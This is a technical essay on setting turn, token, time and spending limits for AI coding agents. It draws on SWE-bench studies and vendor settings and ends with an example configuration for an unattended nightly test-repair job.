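In a second run, the agent had a turn limit, and after each tool result the harness displayed how many turns were left. This time the agent found that `__new__` didn't handle an argument that was already a `String`. It added one check, which returns such an argument unchanged, wrote a new test and ran the module's full set of tests. It finished correctly after 35 turns.

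Gao and Peng say that failed attempts and contradictory ideas had polluted the first agent's reasoning. That explanation fits the later part of the run, but the agent made the decisive mistake when it first reproduced the bug, before its context held any failed repairs. The failed edits were on disk as well as in the history, so even a model with a clean context would have run into the `NameError`. Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons before it answers, and this did not prevent the spiral.

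The pair of runs shows that an agent can get lost like this on a bug that the same model can fix with one small change, but it doesn't show that the turn limit made the difference. Gao and Peng set the limit for this model at the 75th percentile of its unlimited runs, about 44 turns, and the successful run ended after 35, before reaching the limit. Only the countdown could have changed the agent's behaviour. It may have done so, but the same agent can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same settings. Gao and Peng chose this case because it illustrated their argument, and across all 100 tasks the limited agent solved only two more than the unlimited one. To show that the countdown helped, they would need to run both versions many times on the same bug.

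### When coding runs are lost

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to find out when a failing agent loses its chance of success. They ran an agent eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench tasks, with a limit of 100 steps, and picked 47 failed runs on tasks that it sometimes solved. For each failed run, they restored the files and context from various points, let the agent continue many times from each point, and counted the successes. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

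In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the success rate came at or before the agent's first edit. Its median position was 28 percent of the way through the run. The step that caused it usually looked harmless. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to focus on the wrong class. Nine of 32 continuations from just before that step succeeded, but none from just after it did.

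In most of these runs, the agent suffered its largest single loss before there was a failed edit to mislead it. The failed attempts later in the context often result from a wrong diagnosis, though they may make that diagnosis harder to abandon. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total loss, so a gradual effect is also possible. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, with thinking turned off. A smaller model from the same family gave a similar result, with the largest drop 27 percent of the way through the run.

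Shen and colleagues also compared continuing with starting again in 30 of the failed runs, from a point where their estimates favoured a fresh start, on average at step 7. Fresh runs limited to the remaining steps succeeded 39 percent of the time, against 26 percent for continuing. Choosing those points probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the result still suggests that a few steps of history can be worse than none, even when those steps are mostly reading and searching.

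*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, also found that further repair attempts rarely helped once an agent had settled on a wrong diagnosis. Only 18 percent of the failed runs ended soon after the agent could no longer recover.

### The information in a failed attempt

Failed attempts also help programmers find bugs. A failing test rules out one explanation, and an error message may name the line that is wrong. An agent may well repeat an attempt if it loses all record of it.

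Data from Shen and colleagues support this objection. They estimate that restarting every run at step 10, whether or not it was in trouble, would have lowered the success rate by seven percentage points. Keeping the history helps on average but harms some runs, and at step 10 those runs can look much like the others.

Good agents recover from their mistakes. In *Failure as a Process*, successful and failed runs both contained errors, but they differed in how the agent responded. Before the point where recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one error signal in 92 percent of the successful runs but in only 37 percent of the failed ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two agents that each took 32 steps on the same task from the astronomy library Astropy. The agent using Kimi K2 read the code first, made a series of failed edits and finally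 got the test to pass. The agent using GPT-4 started editing on the first step and never got out of its cycle of edits and errors.

A new run can also use what was learned from failed attempts without having those attempts in its context. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a method for collecting training data, gives an example from schemars, a Rust library. Five attempts at one task all failed after the agent made the same one-line edit without testing it. The system turned this pattern into a rule. When a new run matched it, the system had the agent propose eight possible next actions and followed up some of them. The agent never saw the earlier failures, but four of five new runs solved the task. The extra candidates may explain part of the improvement, so the result doesn't prove that keeping failures out of the context helped.

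A harness therefore shouldn't delete everything that went wrong. The useful part of a failed attempt is usually short, such as the fact that a certain edit didn't fix the test, along with the test's output. The dozens of turns of reasoning built on a wrong idea are much less useful. Serval's results are a reason to state the useful facts near the current message, where the model is less likely to follow an older line that contradicts them.

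### Whether length causes failure

Current models complete very long runs, which suggests that errors do not compound without limit. In the tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT 5.5 averaged about 425 steps per task, and one of the longest runs took more than 1,000.

A small calculation shows why it can. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate on each turn has a fixed part a and a part that grows with the share of earlier turns that were wrong:

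```
error rate on the next turn = a + b × (share of earlier turns that were wrong)
error rate in the long run  = a / (1 − b)
```

If b is 0.5, which is strong self-conditioning, a model with a basic error rate of 2 percent ends up at 4 percent, or one mistake every 25 turns. A model with a basic rate of 0.1 percent ends up at 0.2 percent, or one every 500. Both are equally sensitive to their own mistakes, but the better model makes so few that the effect hardly shows. Its long successful runs are therefore weak evidence of how it behaves after a mistake. The formula also leaves out coding agents' ability to correct errors.

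*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the version of SWE-bench. The length of a run could itself cause failure, or hard tasks could both take longer and fail more often.

Mehtiyev and Assunção tried to separate these explanations with 9,374 runs, in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent, but every agent also took more steps on harder tasks. When different agents were compared on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some solved and others didn't, the agents that succeeded took more steps on average (44.0) than those that failed (39.6).

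The reversal rules out length as a simple cause of failure, and task difficulty more likely explains why failed runs are long. Extra turns may still do harm, however. The second comparison mixes strong and weak agents, and the strong ones may take longer because they read more code and run more tests. Each agent tried each task only once, so the data can't show whether an agent does worse on the same task when its run happens to be longer.

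Results on other tasks also suggest that tasks that take more turns are not always harder. *The Tool Decathlon* divided its tasks into thirds by the average number of turns they took, and the longest third was not significantly harder than the middle third. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored better on the longest third than on the middle one. The paper's explanation is that models may fail by stopping too early, before they have looked at enough of the available information.

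The most likely explanation for coding agents is that hard tasks produce long runs, many failing runs go wrong early, and the failed attempts that follow make recovery harder. Nobody has yet measured how much harder in reasoning models. A high turn count is still a warning sign. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent with the ordinary loop solved 39 of 46 SWE-bench tasks when its runs were short but only 34 of 98 when they were long. The paper cautions that such figures don't show that changing the limit would improve success, because the long runs may have been the hard tasks. Testing this would require running the same agent on the same tasks under different limits.

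## Choosing the number of turns

Gao and Peng compared different turn limits on the same tasks with three models. The most common advice, to set the limit at the 75th percentile of turns taken in unlimited runs, comes from their results. The percentile applies to other agents better than the number of turns does, because some agents take several times as many turns as others.

### What the limit is for

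A limit can save money or stop runaways, and a number that suits one purpose is usually wrong for the other.

A turn limit meant to save money has to be low enough to stop ordinary runs regularly. Some of those runs would have succeeded, so the smaller bill comes with fewer solved tasks. A limit meant to stop runaways should be higher than the number of turns needed by nearly every run that could still succeed. It will then rarely take effect and will save little in a normal week.

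### Measuring one's own runs

Both numbers come from the same data, a set of runs without a working turn limit:

1. Choose at least 100 tasks of the kind the agent will get, and run them with the usual model, harness and instructions. Keep a generous spending cap in place. If a run hits the cap, record it as "at least this long" and don't drop it, because the longest runs matter most.
2. Record each run's turns, its cost and whether the result was right, judged by tests or by a reviewer.
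3. Plot the turn counts of solved and unsolved runs separately.
4. Pick a percentile of all runs as a candidate limit. At the 75th percentile, three quarters of the runs finished within the limit.
5. Count the solved runs that were longer than the candidate.
6. Do the same for two or three other candidates, and compare what each one saves with what it loses.
7. Measure again when the model, the harness, the instructions or the kind of task changes.

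Here is an example with invented numbers. A team logs 200 unlimited runs, of which 140 solve their task.

| Turns | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 42 | 4 |
| 21–40 | 56 | 10 |
| 41–60 | 26 | 12 |
| 61–80 | 10 | 10 |
| 81–120 | 5 | 10 |
| 121–200 | 1 | 8 |
| Over 200 | 0 | 6 |

The 75th percentile is 60 turns, since 150 of the 200 runs finished by then. The cost comparison of the candidates below assumes that each run's length is the midpoint of its row's range, or 300 turns for the last row. It uses the earlier formula for a fully cached history (15,000 fixed tokens, 1,500 new tokens per turn, cached tokens at a tenth of the price) and a price of $3 per million full-price input tokens.

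| Limit | Runs cut off | Solved runs among them | Input cost saved | Price of each solved run kept by raising the limit to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 16 | 60% | $3 |
| 80 | 30 | 6 | 51% | $9 |
| 120 | 15 | 1 | 38% | $64 |
| 200 | 6 | 0 | 20% | – |

The last column is the best basis for choosing a limit. Raising the limit from 60 to 80 keeps ten more solved runs at about $3 each, which is almost certainly worth it if the alternative is a programmer's time. Raising it from 80 to 120 keeps five more at $9 each. Raising it to 200 keeps one more for $64, which a team could reasonably accept or reject. The 75th percentile saves the most but isn't the best choice in this example.

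The six longest runs, 3 percent of all runs, account for 38 percent of the input cost. A limit of 200 turns saves a fifth of the bill and loses nothing, so even a loose limit can save a lot if the log contains a few very long runs.

The count in step 5 probably overstates the loss. An agent often has a working fix on disk several turns before it finishes, and an agent that is told its limit may work faster. A team that saves the state of the files after each edit can find the turn when the tests first passed and use that turn instead of the final one.

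Small samples are a bigger problem because they make percentiles imprecise. With 40 runs, the measured 75th percentile of turn counts could easily fall anywhere from the 61st to the 89th percentile of the agent's long-run distribution. With 200 runs, the range narrows to about the 69th to the 81st. Rare long successes are even harder to measure. None of the 140 solved runs took more than 200 turns, but up to about 2 percent of future successes still might.

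The plot shows what a limit would cut off. In the example, a run that reaches turn 80 has only a one in five chance of succeeding. But the long runs are mostly on hard tasks, as the comparison by Mehtiyev and Assunção suggested, so the low success rate doesn't show that the agent would have done better by stopping sooner.

### Three models under limits

Gao and Peng took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, keeping each project's share the same as in the full set. They used ByteDance's open-source TRAE Agent, which has a file editor, a shell and a tool for declaring the task done. They first ran Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1 without a turn limit, then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's turn counts: 44, 52 and 64 for Claude; 19, 28.5 and 44.5 for Gemini; and about 39, 49.5 and about 66 for GPT. After every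 tool result, the harness added a reminder of how many turns were left.

They also tried a one-time extension. The agent started with the lower limit and, if it ran out of turns, received enough extra to reach the next percentile. Each cell below gives the number of tasks solved out of 100, the number of runs that produced no patch, and the total cost.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
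|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 / 0 / $585 | 63 / 0 / $408 | 62 / 0 / $322 |
| 25th percentile | 60 / 16 / $313 | 26 / 63 / $51 | 49 / 26 / $120 |
| 50th percentile | 63 / 11 / $384 | 52 / 24 / $82 | 57 / 10 / $163 |
| 75th percentile | 71 / 3 / $447 | 65 / 4 / $129 | 57 / 3 / $198 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64 / 3 / $324 | 55 / 12 / $78 | 57 / 10 / $123 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70 / 1 / $387 | 64 / 3 / $98 | 59 / 1 / $174 |

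With the turn limit at the 25th percentile, all three models solved many fewer tasks, and Gemini failed to produce a patch in 63 of 100 runs. With the limit at the 75th percentile, the cost fell by 24 percent for Claude, 68 percent for Gemini and 38 percent for GPT. Claude solved four fewer tasks, Gemini two more and GPT five fewer. The cost per solved task fell from $7.80 to $6.30 for Claude, from $6.47 to $1.99 for Gemini and from $5.19 to $3.48 for GPT.

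### Why the longest runs hold most of the cost

With a limit at the 75th percentile, Gemini's turns fell by 28 percent, from 3,925 to 2,808, but its cost fell by 68 percent. Most of the difference comes from the squared growth described earlier, since a limit removes the last and most expensive turns of long runs. The limited runs used 156 million fewer input tokens, or about 139,000 for each turn removed, while the turns in those runs averaged only about 30,000.

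The runs were also uneven in length. Three quarters of Gemini's unlimited runs took 44.5 turns or fewer, so the other 25 runs must have averaged at least 65 turns, more than twice the median. Each of those probably cost several times as much as a median run.

Google's pricing made the saving larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost twice as much per input token when a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens. At the standard rate, the unlimited runs would have cost $343, so about $65 of the $408 was surcharge, and it came from at most about 260 of the 3,925 calls. The bill for the limited runs matches the standard rate to the cent, so none of their prompts exceeded 200,000 tokens. Without the surcharge, the saving would have been 62 percent.

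Claude and GPT show the same pattern less strongly. Claude's turns fell by 13 percent and its cost by 24 percent, while GPT's turns fell by 17 percent and its cost by 38 percent.

### How much of this to believe

Gao and Peng report changes in the solve rate relative to the baseline, so Gemini's "3.17%" improvement is a rise from 63 tasks to 65. The "5.33%" loss for Claude is four tasks, and the "8.06%" loss for GPT is five. They ran each setting once, and differences of this size can easily arise by chance. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) reports two runs of one small model on the full 500 tasks, one with a limit of 50 turns and the other with a limit of 100. Outcomes differed on about 66 tasks, with 43 solved only under the lower limit and about 23 only under the higher one. At that rate, outcomes would differ on about 13 of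 100 tasks, and a gap of several tasks between two runs would be weak evidence of a real difference.

The large losses at the 25th percentile are therefore real, and so are the savings. It is unclear whether the 75th-percentile limit reduces the number of tasks solved. The three models together solved 193 tasks with that limit and 200 without one.

The experiment also gave each agent either both a turn limit and the countdown or neither, so the doubt about what helped in the sympy-22456 case applies to all the results.

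If the agent never saw a turn count and the harness always granted the extension, a limit of 52 turns with 12 more on request would work exactly like a limit of 64. Yet the extendable limit cost 6 to 24 percent less than the corresponding fixed limit. (The abstract gives 12 to 24 percent, which leaves out Gemini's smaller saving in the lower range.) Chance may explain some of the difference, and the agents may have worked faster because they saw a lower limit. Some runs may also not have received the extension. The paper gives two versions of the rule, one in which the harness grants the extension when the task is unfinished and another in which it does so when there is no patch yet. Under the second version, a run that already had a patch would end at the first limit, which would save money by itself.

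Gao and Peng illustrate the extension with django-15161, a task that requires the same small change to many classes. With a fixed limit of 64 turns, Claude spent more than 30 turns debugging a script to test 15 classes at once, and ran out of turns without producing a patch. With an initial limit of 52 turns, it changed the classes one by one, then used a 12-turn extension to run the tests and submit. Both runs allowed 64 turns in total, so seeing a lower limit may have led the agent to choose a simpler plan, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could be luck.

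These costs are without prompt caching, which Gao and Peng switched off to treat the vendors alike. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, recalculated the cost of 600 published coding runs and found that 98.6 percent of input tokens could come from a cache. Ignoring caching overstated the cost by a factor of about seven on average, and eight for runs over 130 turns. If the same share of input tokens had come from a cache at a tenth of the price, the 75th-percentile limit would still have saved roughly 21, 57 and 37 percent, but the savings would have been about $19, $48 and $15 instead of $138, $278 and $124.

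Without caching, removing the turn limit gave Claude four extra solutions at about $35 each. Caching would have reduced that to about $5 each, so the financial case for a tight limit weakens as repeated tokens get cheaper.

### Newer agents take different numbers of turns

The models in this experiment date from the first half of 2025, and their turn counts are no longer typical of the agents in use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on SWE-bench, with 64 runs per model, each capped at 160 turns. Kumar analysed runs of two open models in two harnesses, on tasks in nine programming languages.

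| Model | Harness | Turns per run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | TRAE Agent | median 52, middle half 44–64 | Gao and Peng |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TRAE Agent | median 28.5, middle half 19–45 | Gao and Peng |
| GPT 4.1 | TRAE Agent | median 49.5, middle half 39–66 | Gao and Peng |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | mean 12 | Lin and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | mean 21 | Lin and colleagues |
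| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | mean 22 | Lin and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | mean 37 | Lin and colleagues |
| Qwen3 235B | – | mean 63 | Lin and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | median 60, middle half 44–80 | Kumar |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-agent | median 71, middle half 47–90 | Kumar |
| Qwen3.5-122B | OpenHands | median 97, middle half 85–112 | Kumar |
| Qwen3.5-122B | SWE-agent | median 134, middle half 114–159 | Kumar |

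The right turn limit depends on the model and the harness. A limit of 64 turns, the 75th percentile for Claude 4 Sonnet, is five times what Opus 4.7 needed on average, but it would stop well over three quarters of the Qwen3.5 runs in SWE-agent. Qwen3.5's median run was 37 turns longer in SWE-agent than in OpenHands.

The figures from Kumar probably underrepresent long runs, because the people who assembled the collection wanted successful-looking examples for training and removed every run that had reached its limit. A team that discards interrupted runs before computing its percentiles will likewise set its limit too low.

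Training can also push an agent towards its turn limit. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained an open coding model first on example runs and then with reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the model tended to submit early. After the second, it ran more tests and made more edits, and its runs clustered at 120 to 140 turns, close to the maximum. For an agent like that, the percentiles partly reflect the limit it trained under, so they are a weaker guide to how much work the tasks need.

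### Whether more turns help

Shepard and Albrecht tested four turn limits on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model. One version of the agent had no information about the project. Another had a short file of general advice and notes on the project's structure. A third had a file the researchers had improved by having the model try to fix made-up bugs and correcting the advice where it failed.

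| Limit | No guidance | General guidance | Improved guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 turns | 24.4% | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| 50 turns | 27.6% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| 100 turns | 23.6% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 200 turns | 25.5% | 28.3% | 33.0% |

The agent without guidance did no better with higher limits, though it used 2.3 times as many tokens with a limit of 200 turns as with 25. The agent with the improved guidance kept getting better up to 200 turns. Its guidance file told it to reproduce the bug and trace the cause before editing, and with a limit of 50 turns it apparently used too many on those steps to finish the repair. Editing the instructions can therefore change the best limit, even if the model and tasks stay the same.

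The extra turns did little direct harm. Of the 43 tasks that the unguided agent solved at 50 turns but not at 100, Shepard and Albrecht found only two in which it had written a correct fix and then spoiled it. More often, the agent had explored a different part of the code in the second run.

The 200-turn figures are averages of four trials and the others come from a single trial, so small differences between limits are weak evidence. The researchers also limited the context to 16,000 tokens, far less than current agents use. When the agent ran out of turns, the harness prompted the model for a patch in a single call, and those patches almost never worked.

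### Telling the agent how many turns remain

An agent needs to know its turn limit to plan for it. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents at most 120 commands per task and told them after each command how many they had used. They added the count because agents without it tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing. They mention this only when describing the benchmark setup and give no figures comparing agents with and without the count, but a reminder should be able to prevent this failure.

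A reminder doesn't always keep an agent within its limit. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models have 30 turns per round to improve programs that compete against each other in games. The harness showed the step number and the money spent after every command, yet some models often used all 30 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically took 23, while GPT-5 and o3 stopped after about 15. A competing program can always be improved, so these agents had less reason to stop than one fixing a bug. The instructions also allowed agents to run out of turns while testing or writing documentation, as long as the game program worked.

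A countdown of remaining turns can't make up for a limit that is far too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown the number of turns left throughout its 19-turn runs and still produced no patch for 63 tasks.

One reason may be that models misjudge how much work remains. Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs and asked the model at each turn how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. All five models underestimated the remaining need more often than they overestimated it, on each of four kinds of task. In runs that eventually failed, after 60 percent of the budget was used, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time. An agent told that it has ten turns left may therefore wrongly predict that ten are enough.

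Some setups warn only near the end of a run. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild whole programs, tells the agent to wrap up and make sure its code compiles when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) uses a second model to advise the agent. After step 100 of 150, the adviser is told how many steps the agent has used and instructed to favour submitting any change that addresses the issue.

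If a harness relies on caching, the safest place for a reminder is after the newest tool result, where Gao and Peng put it. Old reminders should stay in the history because deleting them would lose much of the caching discount.

### The dispute over high limits

The argument for a low limit is that some runs continue long after success has become unlikely. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3-Coder model solved 18.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Many of its runs ended within 20 to 30 steps, and none succeeded after step 60. With a limit of 60 steps, that agent would have solved just as many of those tasks.

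People who favour high limits, or none, argue that harder tasks need more turns. In tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT 5.5 averaged about 425 steps per task, so a limit of 200 would have stopped an average run before it was halfway through. The tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) are sequences of requests that each take hours, and every request builds on the code the agent wrote for the previous one. The strongest model completed only 18.5 percent of these sequences. A limit based on ordinary bug fixes would end many such runs before the agent could finish, wasting the money already spent on them.

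Hopeless tasks may also waste less computing than one would expect. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, all 19 agents failed on the same 55 of the 500 tasks. Those tasks made up 11 percent of the set and used 12.4 percent of the computing, only slightly more per task than average.

Stopping early can even increase the total computing used if another attempt follows. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs to simulate a setup in which a larger model restarts a task from the beginning if a small model fails or runs out of time. Very short time limits stopped the small model on tasks it would have solved, so the larger model had to redo them. The longest limit they tested, two hours, saved the most computing, 16.4 percent compared with using the large model alone. But the average task took 84.5 minutes instead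 of 41.6, so the saving suits work that nobody is waiting for. The simulation used the benchmark's tests to decide when the small model had failed, and a real team would need a reliable check of its own.

Extensions let a team set a low limit and still allow some longer runs. *SWE-Duel* (2026), in which agents set each other programming tasks, allows 50 steps, then up to three extensions of six steps each if required files are missing. A program can check that condition. The 18 extra steps help an agent that has nearly finished, but they're of little use for a task that needs several hundred.

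These arguments are mostly about limits meant to save money, and they don't justify having no limit at all. A team whose tasks need 400 turns can set an emergency stop at 1,000 and almost never reach it. The stop doesn't reduce the number of tasks solved as long as it is well above the length of the longest successful runs, and it caps the loss if a run gets stuck overnight.

A reasonable starting point for an emergency stop is twice the length of the longest solved run in the log. In the invented example, that run took 160 turns, so the stop would be at 320. It would not have stopped any of the 200 logged runs, but with the same prices and full caching it would cap the input cost of a run at about $26. The team could combine it with a lower limit of 80 or 120 turns that is extended if the agent is still making progress, and treat any run that reaches 320 as a fault to investigate.

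## Setting the limit for the main agent

The four products below count different things toward the limit, and three of them have no limit until a team sets one.

### Settings and defaults

Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, runs the same loop as Claude Code and has separate limits for turns and spending. OpenAI's sample configuration file for Codex includes a token budget in its Chinese edition, *示例配置*. *Session management* describes a turn limit for Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which starts Copilot or another agent in response to repository events, limits how long the agent can run, according to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*.

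| Product | Version or date | Setting | What it counts | Default | When the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Claude Code 2.1.217 or later | `max_turns` | Turns with tool calls | No limit | The run ends with an error |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Claude Code 2.1.217 or later | `max_budget_usd` | Dollars, including subagents | No limit | The run ends with an error |
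| OpenAI's Codex | September 2026 | `limit_tokens`, under `features.rollout_budget` | Weighted tokens, including subagents | Off | Codex aborts the run |
| Google's Gemini CLI | July 2026 | `model.maxSessionTurns` | Turns in a session | −1, meaning no limit | Interactive: no more requests to the model. Scripted: exit with an error |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | May 2026 | `timeout-minutes` | Minutes of the agent's step | 20 | The step times out |

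Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in production.

The Codex entry is most likely to be out of date. In September, OpenAI still marked the token budget as under development, and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows Codex going from version 0.165.0 to 0.170.0 between October 27 and November 18. Anyone relying on the budget should check that their installed version enforces it.

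According to Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026), Gemini CLI stopped serving individual subscribers and free users on June 18, 2026, but remains available with enterprise licences and paid API keys. Its replacement, Antigravity CLI, lacked some of Gemini CLI's features at launch, so a team's turn limit may not carry over when it switches.

### Traps in counting

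One turn can hold many tool calls, so a limit of 30 turns allows 300 searches if the model requests ten at a time. This hardly matters for reading files, but it does for a tool that charges per call. With Anthropic's kit, a developer can count calls in a hook, a function that the harness runs before each tool call and that can reject it. The run continues after a rejection. The model receives the rejection as a tool result and usually tries something else, which takes another turn.

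Anthropic's kit doesn't count the final text-only answer as a turn, but a harness that counts every model call does. With such a harness, the repair of `auth.ts` would need a limit of four instead of three. The difference is trivial at 80 turns, but a small lookup agent with a limit of two could be stopped before it answers.

Frameworks such as LangGraph represent an agent as a graph of steps, some of which don't call the model. If calling the model is one step and running the tools is another, a limit of 30 steps allows about 15 turns. Adding a step that checks each result reduces that to 10.

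Google describes the Gemini CLI setting in several ways. *Session management* refers to exchanges between user and model, Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* refers to user, model and tool turns, and Google's *Troubleshooting guide* refers to conversational turns. The wording leaves it unclear whether one request that sets off 50 rounds of tool calls counts as one turn or 50. A short test can settle it:

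1. Set `maxSessionTurns` to 3.
2. From a script, give the agent one request that needs five commands, each of which depends on the previous result.
3. Check the exit code. Google's *Headless mode reference* lists 53 for a run that exceeded the turn limit. If the agent finishes all five commands in separate rounds and exits with 0, the setting doesn't limit rounds of the agent loop.

The Gemini CLI count also covers a whole session. If it includes tool rounds, a limit of 100 ends a session after ten requests of ten rounds each, and the user has to start a new one. In Anthropic's kit, a message still waiting at the limit restarts the count, so nine such messages could raise a limit of 30 turns to 300. A script can avoid this by sending one request and accepting no further messages during the run.

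### What a turn limit misses

The turn counter goes up by one per round, no matter how much the round costs or how long it takes. Each limit below stops a kind of failure that the counter doesn't show.

A money limit can stop a run whose turns have become unusually expensive. With full caching, 120 turns of the example agent from earlier cost about $4.30 in input. If someone adds the current time to the first line of the instructions, every call misses the cache, and the same 120 turns cost about $37.50. A $10 limit would stop that run before it was halfway through.

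Developers who build their own spending limit need to include what subagents spend. In the results from Anthropic's kit, the `usage` field covers only the main agent, while `model_usage` also covers the subagents.

A token limit is useful when the cost in dollars is unknown or fixed, as with a subscription or a model on the team's own machines. It can stop an agent that takes few turns but fills them with huge outputs. If the agent prints four 25,000-token logs in one turn, the next 20 calls read an extra two million tokens in total. Codex can also shorten each tool output before storing it. OpenAI's sample limits each output to 12,000 tokens, which would reduce the extra reading to 960,000 tokens.

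How long a token budget lasts depends on how tokens are weighted. Codex has one weight for tokens the model generates and another for tokens it reads, and both default to 1. If every token read counts in full, the example agent's reading alone uses up the sample budget of 100,000 tokens on its sixth call. An earlier example, from rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, gives tokens read a weight of 0.1, which makes the same budget last until the 29th call. If cached tokens turn out not to count at all, the budget lasts until the 58th call, even with a weight of 1. A team should therefore measure how much of the budget a typical task uses before choosing a value.

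Codex can also overshoot its budget slightly. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, explains that a response already in progress may finish before Codex aborts the run. Subagents share the budget, and each may also finish a response. Codex also aborts later responses, because the budget stays exhausted.

A limit on total (wall-clock) time can stop a run that is waiting and spending almost nothing. By default, Codex waits five minutes when a model's response stalls, and it retries an interrupted response up to five times. Six stalled attempts could take 30 minutes, all within one turn. GitHub's default 20-minute limit would end the agent's step before then. Other jobs in the same workflow have a default limit of 360 minutes, so a script that starts an agent outside the agent step could hang for six hours.

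GitHub checks the `stop-after` setting when the agent's job is about to start, so the setting doesn't limit how long a run lasts. With `stop-after: +48h`, no new run begins after the 48 hours are up, but a run already in progress continues.

A time limit on each command stops commands that hang. Many test programs have a watch mode, which waits for files to change and never exits. If the agent starts one on turn 3, the turn count can stay at 3 overnight. A total time limit would end the whole run, but a command limit ends only the command and returns an error, so the model can try again without watch mode. Codex has a default limit of 60 seconds for tools on external servers connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools.

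The command limit has to be longer than the slowest command the agent needs. If the test suite takes eight minutes and the limit is two, every test run times out, and the agent may start repairing code that already works. A time limit can also apply to the wrong agent. Google's *Antigravity CLI Changelog* records a fix in version 1.0.2 for a 60-second timeout that cut off the main agent as well as the subagents.

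A spending limit on the account with the model provider covers runs that the harness doesn't track. If a faulty schedule starts 200 copies of a job, each with a $10 limit, together they can spend $2,000 without any copy exceeding its own limit. An account limit caps their combined spending and also covers any script without a limit of its own. However, once the limit is reached, every other agent on the account stops too. Where the provider allows it, giving each job a separate key with its own limit avoids that.

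### Alerts, refilling balances and exemptions

An alert notifies someone of the spending but doesn't stop it. When an agent spends as fast as the accounting agent did, even a short delay in responding is expensive.

A prepaid balance limits spending only if it can run out. If the vendor automatically charges a card another $50 whenever the balance falls below $10, a stuck agent can keep spending for as long as the card works. The effective limit is then the cap on automatic payments, if there is one.

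Gemini CLI has a setting with the same effect, `billing.overageStrategy`, which controls what happens when the user's quota runs out and paid credits are available. The default, `ask`, prompts the user each time. With `always`, the agent continues on the credits without asking. For an unattended job, `never` is the safest value because it prevents the agent from spending credits after the quota runs out.

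Exemptions can also leave some accounts without a limit. By default, GitHub's limit on how often a user may start a workflow exempts people with write, maintain or admin rights, who are often the people whose accounts run scripts. Setting `ignored-roles` to an empty list applies the limit to everyone.

A vendor may use the word "budget" or "limit" for any of these. The account owner needs to find out whether requests fail once spending reaches the set amount, because if they don't, the setting is only an alert.

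### An unattended job that repairs failing tests

Suppose the team from the previous section wants an agent to repair failing tests every night. The job runs on GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, and uses Anthropic's kit. The team has the invented log of 200 runs, and its test suite takes two minutes. The relevant settings are:

```
# workflow file
concurrency:
  group: nightly-repair
jobs:
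  repair:
    timeout-minutes: 75

# test script in package.json
"test": "timeout -k 10 360 vitest run"

# Python script that starts the agent
options = ClaudeAgentOptions(
    permission_mode="dontAsk",
    allowed_tools=["Read", "Glob", "Grep", "Edit", "Bash(npm *)"],
    max_turns=120,
    max_budget_usd=10.00,
)
```

| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 120 | In the log, 139 of the 140 solved runs finished within 120 turns. Keeping the last one would have cost $64. |
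| Money per run | $10 | A full run of 120 turns costs a little over $5: about $4.30 for input and $0.90 for output, at 500 tokens per turn and $15 per million. Doubling that leaves room for long test logs. |
| Total time | 75 minutes | At ten seconds each, 120 model calls take 20 minutes. Fifteen test runs take another 30. The limit is one and a half times the total. |
| Time per test run | 360 seconds | This is three times the normal length of the suite, to allow for a slow machine. |
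| Grace period | 10 seconds | A test process that ignores the request to stop gets ten seconds before the system kills it. |
| Runs at once | 1 | Two agents repairing the same tests would duplicate the work and could produce conflicting edits. |
| Provider limit | $350 a month | Thirty-one runs at $10 each cost $310. The rest allows four extra runs started by hand. The job has its own key. |

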